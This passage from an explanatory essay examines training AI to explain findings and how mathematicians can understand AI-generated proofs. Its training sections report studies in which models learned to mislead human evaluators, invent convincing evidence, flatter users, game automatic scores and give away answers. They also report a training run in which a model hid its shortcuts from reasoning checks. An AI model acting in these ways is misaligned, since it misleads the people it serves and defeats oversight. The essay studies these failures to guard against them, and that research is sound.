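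AI judges and simulated readers are also useful for finding obvious faults. If a simulated reader can't answer a question after reading an explanation, the text may have left out a necessary fact, and a person can check. Simulated readers can also help researchers discard questions that are too easy before the few available specialists take the test. In both cases, a mistake by the simulated reader wastes some time but does not lead to a false conclusion about learning.

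Using these scores to train a model is riskier than using them to choose among finished drafts, because the model can learn to exploit the scores' flaws. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) scored how well each step of an AI tutor's lesson plan suited the learner, then trained a model to do better on the lowest-scoring cases. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, but ratings from 31 educators, who did not know which plans came from the trained model, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in every activity, which raised its score because each step was scored separately.

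A sensible approach is to use a simulated reader to narrow hundreds of drafts down to two or three, then test those on people. The human trial should also include a few drafts that the simulated reader rejected, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether it is discarding the explanations people learn from best.

These checks would have to start almost from scratch for scientists, because the participants in these studies were mostly schoolchildren, undergraduates and members of the public. A specialist may be easier to simulate than a child in one respect. A model trained on the literature up to last month resembles a well-read chemist who has not yet heard of a new finding, so less of its knowledge has to be suppressed. But the model has also been trained on the literature of every neighbouring field, and it doesn't tire during a long proof. An explanation that relies on an obscure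 theorem from another field might therefore seem clear to the simulated chemist but confuse most real ones.

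## Can a model be trained to make people understand?

A simulated reader can help pick the best of ten drafts, but a model that wrote good drafts in the first place would be more useful. Developers train language models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures, which is very often how much people approve of an answer.

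### What training on approval teaches

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The first model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. This works well when people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, the model can score just as well by making a wrong answer look right as by finding the right one. Readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's study found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon, so training on their ratings could have taught a model to add jargon.

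*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training models on human approval makes them more misleading. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgments of this task.

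| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, if at all. The first model's invented evidence became more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. The second model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

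These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but never the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two experiments or the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

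The flaw makes the study less informative about chatbots, but it also makes the study resemble the situation of someone rating an explanation of a new finding. A chemist who can't follow the AI's analysis has to judge the argument much as the reward model did, without the passage. The situations are only partly alike, because an AI that has made a real discovery usually has the information it needs to be right.

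Later research found a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It measured misleading language separately, and on one benchmark it found more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) after RLHF. Paltering is a particular worry in explanations of science because checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can bias the reward, and therefore the model, towards agreeing with users. A model trained this way could reassure scientists that a finding fits their theory when it contradicts it.

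### A reward for comprehension

Developers could instead score an explanation by what it does for the learner. A simple version of such a reward is

R = G − aF − bL

G is the learner's gain on transfer tasks, which the learner does without seeing the explanation again. F measures how much of the explanation is false, and L measures how much it gives away the test answers. The weights a and b set the size of the penalty for each.

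The formula leaves out the control group. This does no harm when training compares explanations of the same finding, because subtracting the control group's gain would lower all their scores equally. Researchers do need the control group to measure how much the finished model's explanations help.

Measuring G on people is too slow for training. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a tutor on 10,000 mathematics problems with eight conversations per problem, so one pass takes 80,000 conversations. The student was a language model, as in most such projects. Developers could also train a reward model, as in RLHF, to predict how much people learned in past trials. The reward model would need a great many trials, because results from a dozen readers per text are very noisy.

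A model can raise its estimated G without teaching people more. It can learn to write for the simulated student's peculiarities, as in the lesson-plan study where the automatic score rose and educators' ratings fell. If one program writes all the questions, the model can learn which kinds of fact its questions tend to cover. And if people take the test right after the lesson, a text they forget within a week will score as well as one they remember.

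A proof checker can determine F for formal statements, but prose needs experts or an AI judge. Leaving out the hardest step of an argument doesn't count as a falsehood, so a model can lower F by explaining less. Including a falsehood may also raise the model's score. Suppose an explanation claims that nickel always prevents cracking, and this gives the right answer for 19 of the 20 alloys on the test. Learners who believe it will do very well, and if a is small, the gain will outweigh the penalty.

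A gate would prevent this trade by giving any explanation with a false statement a fixed low score, whatever people learned from it. The judge's mistakes would then do more harm. A judge trained on the existing metallurgy literature might mark a correct explanation as false because the finding contradicts that literature, and the model would learn to explain something more conventional.

L is awkward in science because an explanation has to state the finding. It should hold back the answers to the transfer questions. The easiest protection is to draw the questions after the model has written the text, although a model could still list enough cases to cover most of the questions. A strict judge could penalise such lists, but it might also penalise a good account of the mechanism, since a reader who understands the mechanism can work out every answer from it.

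### Tutors that learned not to tell

In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' mathematics tutoring system, a small language model tutored another through a problem. The student model then tried the problem again with access to the conversation. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty λ if any AI judge rejected the teaching, for example because the tutor had given away the solution.

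| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer almost every time. Larger penalties mostly stopped this, but success also rose less. It is hard to say how much of that difference was lost learning, because a student who copied the answer counted as a success.

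Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, fixed this by testing the student on a variant of the problem with different numbers or a new story. Before the test, the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. The student attempts the variant 16 times, and the program compares the student's success rate with its rate before any tutoring. The reward is the normalised gain if the student improved and the raw gain if it did not.

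A student that improves from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 out of 16 has a gain of 0.50. With only 16 attempts, luck alone would typically move this figure by about 0.16 in either direction. The system slightly reduces positive gains when the tutor is long-winded. If an AI judge finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead of the gain.

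This is the closest published version of the comprehension reward. Giving away the solution no longer helped the tutor's score, yet a tutor trained without the gates still did it in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated gain. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a habit that the reward doesn't penalize. The habit might do people a lot of harm, as the students who practised with GPT Base show. A simulated student doesn't stop thinking when offered the answer, so this harm would not appear in its scores.

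Training also changed some of the tutor's habits that weren't part of the reward. The tutor more than doubled how often it asked the student to justify an answer. But it stopped reducing its help over time, which human teachers do so that students learn to work alone. Reducing help benefits students on later problems, and the reward covered only the current one. A model trained to explain findings would probably also neglect anything that doesn't help scientists until a month later.

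An automatic scorer rated replies from the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, above human teachers' replies in 89% of comparisons, up from 82% before training. The study did not test the tutor with human learners, and Macina and colleagues treat transfer to them as a separate question.

Some evidence from human students supports a related use of reinforcement learning. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools that combined an AI tutor with a system that had learned to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. Students whose problems were chosen by the system did better on a final exam, taken without AI, than students who got the problems in a fixed order. However, the system had learned only which problem to set next, not how to explain anything.

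### Training on articles that a simulated reader learned from

Soós and colleagues tested their trained model's explanations on people. They used their simulated reader to score machine-written news articles about the 2,747 abstracts, then trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate the articles that had a positive simulated gain. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because they used the score only to choose the model's training examples.

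On 300 new abstracts, the model's articles had an average simulated gain of 0.168, compared with 0.149 for a version trained on all the articles. But the same simulated reader had filtered the training articles, so the model may just have learned to suit that reader.

The human trial compared the trained model with an agentic system, which was the strongest of the automatic alternatives and used the same small base model. It covered 20 topics and 640 readings.

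| Measure | Agentic system | Trained model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before reading | 0.410 | 0.424 | |
| Score after reading | 0.855 | 0.881 | .032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | .695 |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | .048 |

The raw gains are almost the same. With six questions per article, a difference of 0.011 is one extra correct answer for every 15 articles. About half of the trained model's lead after reading was already there before reading.

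The normalised gain makes the difference look larger because the same improvement counts for more when a reader starts with a higher score. It also depends on how the researchers average it. Calculated from the average scores in the table, it is about 0.75 for the agentic system and 0.79 for the trained model, a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.06. Soós and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the normalised gain, since readers got more than 85% of the questions right afterwards, which left little room to show a difference. A harder test with transfer tasks would have been a better solution. The trained model's articles may teach slightly more, but this trial can't establish that.

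The trial also can't show that filtering helped, because people never read articles by the version trained on all the examples. Any advantage could have come from training on that kind of article, filtered or not.

Readers' preferences were much clearer. When people compared two articles on the same abstract, they chose the trained model's in 87% of cases. The learning results favoured the same model, so this isn't evidence that liking and learning conflict. But a preference rate measures how consistently people choose one text over another, and they could consistently choose one that is only slightly better. They also had the abstract in front of them, so they could check the articles as well as learn from them. Of the 76 valid reasons they gave, 47 were about accuracy and 19 about clarity. The 87% is therefore almost no guide to how much the articles teach.

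Soós and colleagues give examples of what the trained model did better. Its articles were more likely to keep negative findings, explain what a number meant and include details of a mechanism. These are good qualities, but the questions also tended to ask about them. Caveats rarely help anyone answer a multiple-choice question, and the researchers warn that rewarding the simulated gain directly could lead a model to sacrifice nuance and scientific caution, as well as overfit to the questions or the simulator.

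### Explanations written for a student model

Other researchers have included the student in the training process. Pruthi and colleagues had scored highlighted words by how much they helped a student model imitate a teacher model. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes and colleagues went further by automatically adjusting the explanations to help the student more. The students learned to imitate the teacher better than with earlier kinds of explanation.

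Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, applied a similar idea to written explanations at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their teacher model receives a mathematics or programming problem together with its solution and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. This is close to the position of an AI that already has a result and needs to explain it. Its reward is

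reward = U − λS

U measures the probability the student model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. It gives extra weight to the least probable part, so that one baffling step still counts in a long solution. S compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to each word of the explanation, when the teacher is given the solution and the student only the question. It is large when a step makes sense only to somebody who already has the answer. The weight λ sets how much S counts.

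Without S, the teacher could score well by repeating the solution. The student would then assign the solution a high probability but learn nothing it could use on another problem. Cetin and colleagues found that a poor balance between the terms led to repetitive, overlong explanations.

With the right balance, the method worked very well when the students were models. A student model with seven billion parameters averaged 39.2% on three difficult tests before training. Its average rose to 46.6% when it was trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and to 49.5% when it was trained instead on explanations from a teacher no bigger than itself. The researchers also sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a new student on each. A set's rank correlated with its student's later performance at above 0.89, far more strongly than simulated learning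 correlated with human learning.

People may need something different from what S rewards. S discourages steps that a small language model would not expect, but a new scientific finding often depends on such a step. A proof, for example, might introduce an object that seems irrelevant until the last line. A good teacher would keep the step and prepare the reader for it, while a model rewarded using S might take a more predictable route or hide the step in familiar-looking text. A test on mathematicians could show which happens, but all the published results come from student models.

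### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A student model may accept a wrong explanation as readily as a right one. Prover-verifier games address this by training a model to deceive the checker. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used these games to make solutions more legible, meaning easier for people to follow and check.

They first trained a model solely to get school mathematics problems right. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether the solutions were correct, and took longer.

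The game has two players, a large "prover" and a much smaller "verifier". In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky, which the program assigns at random. It earns a reward when it convinces the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. In the next round, the verifier trains on these solutions too, so it becomes harder to fool.

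By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct more often. But they were correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for accuracy.

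A verifier that used a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one that used a ten-thousandth made training unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have helped, but it makes sense that a text written to convince an expert won't suit a beginner.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a weaker model can check it. In their experiment, the solver's answers were correct on 57.0% of problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for an ordinary prover-verifier game. The ordinary version had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain part of its low score. They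 did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Being able to check a solution is different from understanding it. The contractors judged whether solutions were correct, but they didn't have to solve a similar problem afterwards. In a comprehension reward, these games would be most useful for F, because a judge trained against a skilled deceiver should miss fewer false statements.

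The sneaky prover could also help measure G. Its errors became subtler over the rounds and seemed harder for people to spot, although this part of the human study had design flaws. Researchers could show readers an AI's explanation and later ask them to find the mistake in a convincing but wrong argument about a related case. Someone who had only memorised the explanation would probably struggle.

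### Does it matter how the AI found the result?

An explanation could score well on every term of the comprehension reward and still misreport how the AI reached its result. For example, Cetin and colleagues' teacher has the solution from the start but writes as if it were working the problem out for the first time. The text may be an excellent lesson without recording how anyone found the answer. F might not catch this, because a judge can compare claims about alloys with the evidence but usually can't see what happened inside the model.

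Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, and 99.8% of theirs did. But a translation could meet this standard even if it replaced all of the solver's reasoning.

An accident at Google suggests that rewarding models for reasoning that reads well is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the text would have been badly misleading about the model's behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A reward for clear teaching could similarly lead a model to leave false starts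 and lucky guesses out of its written reasoning while still making them.

It therefore seems better to leave the reasoning alone and train a separate model, like Kim and Lee's translator, to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues also suggested this, partly because they worried that pressure on a model's reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. Scientists could then compare the readable explanation with the original reasoning, though even the original may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

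Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that many users need a different kind of explanation from the one developers need. A developer debugging a system asks how the algorithm decided, while a nurse who has to act on a recommended dose asks why it makes sense for this patient. Meske and colleagues based their design principles partly on interviews with six nurses and six AI experts, and did not measure learning. A language model can usually give a medical reason for a wrong dose too, so the nurse also needs evidence that the recommendation is right.

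Scientists are used to explanations that leave out how a result was found, because research papers normally present the reasons for a result in logical order, whatever order the researchers found them in. Philosophers call this a rational reconstruction. It is good enough for a theorem with a complete proof, because the proof supports the theorem however the AI found it. The same is largely true of a material that independent laboratories have made and tested, as long as the explanation of its properties has passed its own tests.

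When the evidence depends on how the AI searched, readers need more than a reconstruction. They also need to know how many hypotheses the AI tried and which data it left out. Suppose an AI tests 20 unrelated hypotheses, all of them false, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. The chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An explanation that presents a hypothesis that looked significant as if it were the only one tested could be clear, plausible and easy to learn from, but leave readers far too confident in the result.

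A transfer test also isn't enough for people who will go on using the AI's predictions. An AI that predicts whether alloys will crack might rely partly on which laboratory tested them, while its explanation mentions only crystal structure. Engineers could learn some correct metallurgy from this explanation and pass a transfer test on it. They would still be wrong about when to trust the AI, and might find out only when alloys arrived from a new laboratory.

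## How can we tell whether a research field has understood an AI's proof?

Trials can show what individual readers learn from a text, but thousands of mathematicians may rely on a major theorem without reading its proof. That does no harm if some of them understand the proof well enough to explain it, build on it and answer the others' questions. In 2026, AI systems began proving important theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs, so we can no longer safely assume that every theorem has mathematicians who understand its proof this well.

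The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and says that all the inputs at which the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement as a four-page note backed by source code in Lean but no paper.

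The code is 17 million lines long. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose filled more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that he had been joking and the true length was about 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at ten a day would take more than 16 years.

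### What the computers checked

A day after the announcement, the people who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, based on questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published earlier that month.

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. This check matters because a changed definition can go unnoticed in a long proof. If one file redefined "prime" so that no number was prime, any claim about all primes would be trivially true. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative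 to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers verified the whole proof in under half an hour.

The checks leave almost no doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody needed to know why it is true to run them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

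Other AI proofs have weaker guarantees. People wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, but for less famous results an AI may write the formal statement as well as the proof. If the AI translates the English statement wrongly, the computer checks a different theorem. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) raises this problem for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in early October, about 42% of which had Lean proofs.

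A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that this happened with OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A mathematician could study the written proof closely and understand an argument that no computer had checked. Anyone who writes up Alpöge's proof in prose will face the same difficulty, because the checks apply only to the code.

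### From raw data to readable mathematics

OpenAI's October manuscripts got a mixed reception. *Primes between 8th powers?* calls most of them unreadable and notes that by mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn at least three and corrected 12 others. On 26 October the company released three more discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics, with a different approach. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each field.

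The physics result concerned the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force. A group of experts can usefully trace the ideas in such a proof to the earlier work they came from. Somebody has to recognise the ideas to do this, whereas people can accept a computer-checked proof without understanding them.

Experts quickly understood one of the early October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that only keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from a certain boundary. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks and found no new concepts in it, only unexpected connections between familiar ones. Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among the people studying the proof, were unusually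 well prepared to read it because it relied partly on techniques they had pioneered. Torres reports a number theorist's comment that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people can have that background.

An earlier result on the zeta function also became readable. In August a version of Claude proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, raising the proven share from about 42%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the model coordinated about sixty copies of itself and wrote about 31 million tokens (pieces of words) of mathematics. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and a formal version followed in Lean. Later, an independent proof by another method gave the same bounds.

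In May, an AI solved a famous Erdős problem, but there is less evidence that mathematicians have understood its solution. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, and the AI showed that it can grow faster than that. In a comment that OpenAI published, the mathematician Noga Alon writes that the construction uses fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory in "an elegant and clever way". Alon evidently understood the solution, but his comment doesn't include enough detail for anyone to reconstruct it.

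### The dispute over proofs that nobody can read

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes opinions ranging from total opposition to AI in mathematics to enthusiasm for mathematics done without humans. Much of the disagreement is about what a proof is for.

The mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known answer long before language models. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers were hard to follow for anyone who didn't share his background. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay out because they thought he would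 soon leave nothing to prove, though Thurston believed plenty of good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and that subject grew.

Thurston's account covers only his own career, so it can't prove much. But it shows that a run of correct theorems can leave a field with fewer people who understand it, and AI systems now produce far more theorems than Thurston did.

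De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. In their view, proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since a mathematician can in principle go through the argument alone. The proofs in journals are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The usual defence is that somebody could turn them into formal proofs, which makes formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI is a reason to reconsider that ideal.

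Events in November make De Toffoli and Duede's position harder to defend. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It was clear enough that an expert had spent months reading it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. So the correct proof was the unreadable one. De Toffoli and Duede accept that people make mistakes, but the episode shows how much a formal check can add to even very careful reading.

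They also acknowledge that mathematicians trust one another outside their own areas. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of well over 10,000 pages, and nearly everybody who uses the theorem takes it on trust. In principle, a person could read either that proof or Alpöge's code. The important difference is that specialists can explain the ideas behind the classification. That difference depends on what people understand, so it could disappear without any change to the code for the Riemann hypothesis.

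Another view is that a theorem adds to public knowledge no matter who finds it. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption, whether or not anybody understands Alpöge's proof. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most of the consequences already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. These results are a large gain, but they don't tell anyone what to try on the next problem, which is a large part of what mathematicians want from a proof.

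People who welcome AI proofs often want to understand them too. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. For Tao, the most valuable step is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett also describes an essay by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, who imagine AI agents distilling a vast store of machine-found mathematics and mathematicians interpreting it. Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July but says he held these views before then.

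The computer scientist Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how a machine might understand programs, brings a different perspective. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an AI's baffling proof may have an equivalent version that people could follow. His thesis program looked for familiar patterns in a piece of code and replaced each with a reference to a library, so that the rewritten code was shorter and used known ideas. The same could work for proofs, which are closely related to programs. He proposes judging a proof by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. For a library and a proof together, the quantity to make small is

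total length = length of the library + length of the proof written with it

Suppose a 300-line proof contains the same 50-line argument four times. Stating the argument once as a lemma and citing it in one line at each of the four places shortens the proof to 100 + 50 + 4 = 154 lines. People can also learn the lemma and use it elsewhere.

Letovsky admits that size may not be the only criterion. Programmers know that the shortest version of a program can be the hardest to read. If understanding is an ability, a short proof can help people acquire it but can't show that anybody has.

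History also gives a reason to wait before judging whether a field will understand a proof. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a nearly complete proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. It was 500 pages long, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas in Alpöge's proof will take years too. If so, the fact that few people understood the proof in its first weeks is weak evidence about whether anybody ever will. But a readable proof doesn't always follow. For decades after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, nobody found one that people could check without a computer.

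### Testing understanding of a single proof

Researchers in mathematics education have worked out how to test whether a student understands a proof. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (2012), Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues divide this understanding into seven parts. Three concern individual statements and steps, and four concern the proof as a whole.

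Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show all seven. Multiplying the primes in any finite list together and adding 1 gives a number N. Like every whole number above 1, N has a prime factor, q. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so q isn't on the list. Therefore, no finite list can contain every prime.

| What the question tests | Sample question | Good answer |
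|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime factor of N? | A prime that divides N exactly |
| Role of a statement | Does the proof claim that N is prime? | No, only that some prime divides N |
| Reason for a step | Why isn't q on the list? | Every prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1 |
| Main idea | What is the proof's idea in one sentence? | From any list of primes, build a number that none of them divides |
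| Structure | Which part shows that q exists, and which shows that it is new? | Every number above 1 has a prime factor, and adding 1 makes that factor new |
| Transfer | Can you adapt the proof to primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? | Yes, if N is 4 times the product of the listed primes, minus 1 |
| Examples | What happens with the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13? | N = 30,031 = 59 × 509, and both factors are new |

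A student who has memorised the proof can answer the first three questions and perhaps the fourth, but the transfer question takes more thought. The new N leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A product of numbers that each leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, so N must have at least one prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3. As before, that factor isn't on the list.

An examiner can then ask whether the same method works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A natural attempt is to multiply the listed primes by 4 and add 1. If the list contains only 5, this gives 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3. The method fails because the product of two such numbers leaves a remainder of 1. There are infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 1, but proving it takes a different construction. A student who sees this knows what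 the argument depends on, and could probably have predicted where it would fail.

For Alpöge's proof, questions about single steps matter much less, because computers have checked every step and nobody needs to remember them. Questions about main ideas, structure, transfer and examples still matter, but at first nobody has an answer key. Lean can help check answers about structure. An examiner could ask a number theorist which parts of the proof depend on a particular lemma, then remove the lemma and see which files no longer compile. The answer would apply only to this proof, since another proof of the theorem might not need the lemma.

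Another good way to test whether someone understands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is to ask which step fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. This function, known since the 1930s, has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function, but it can't be written as a product over the primes, and some of its zeros lie off the critical line. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore contain a step that fails for this function. Someone who can identify that step and explain why it fails has understood something important about why the hypothesis is true.

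### Who wrote the exposition?

Nobody can test every member of a field, so outsiders have to look for public signs that its members understand a proof. One traditional sign is that people other than the discoverer write expositions of it. Several appeared within ten days of Alpöge's announcement. McBurnett lists a 265-page account by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, and an interactive map of the proof by Bartosz Naskręcki, with links to the code.

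Before language models, a correct 265-page exposition of a proof was strong evidence that its author understood it, since hardly anyone could have written one without understanding the proof. But Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's account at his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's. Both mathematicians may have learned a great deal in the process, but readers can't tell how much from the text alone.

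The length of an account doesn't show whether the proof has been understood either. On average, each of the 265 pages covers about 64,000 lines of code. An account that short may contain ideas that make most of the code unnecessary to read, or it may leave out the hard parts. It helps that Adriazola's account states which steps are taken on trust. According to McBurnett, Tao calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because models tend to explain trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly.

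Ten expositions of a proof may also be much weaker evidence of understanding than ten independent ones if the same few models drafted them all. A better check would be to ask several experts, separately and without AI help, to name the proof's main idea and its hardest step. If experts who have not discussed the proof or read the same exposition give similar answers, they have probably found something real in the proof.

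Understanding is harder to fake in a lecture, provided that the speaker takes questions. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist. The size of the audience shows only how much they wanted to understand the proof. The specialists' questions, and how well a speaker answers them without help, would be far better evidence of understanding.

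### Do shorter proofs mean better understanding?

Mathematicians often shorten a proof once they see why it works, as Abel's six pages suggest. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote Alpöge's proof in about 300,000 lines. The original was roughly 58 times as long, so the rewrite is enormous progress by Letovsky's measure.

But much of the original may have been padding. Landymore reports that Alpöge joked that he had tried to make the proof long, and bet that most of it was unnecessary. Removing unneeded code requires little insight into number theory. An AI could also do all of the shortening. The new proof would then be easier for people to learn, but nobody would have learned it yet. Moving 100,000 lines into Mathlib would also make the proof look shorter, so Letovsky's total has to include any additions to the library.

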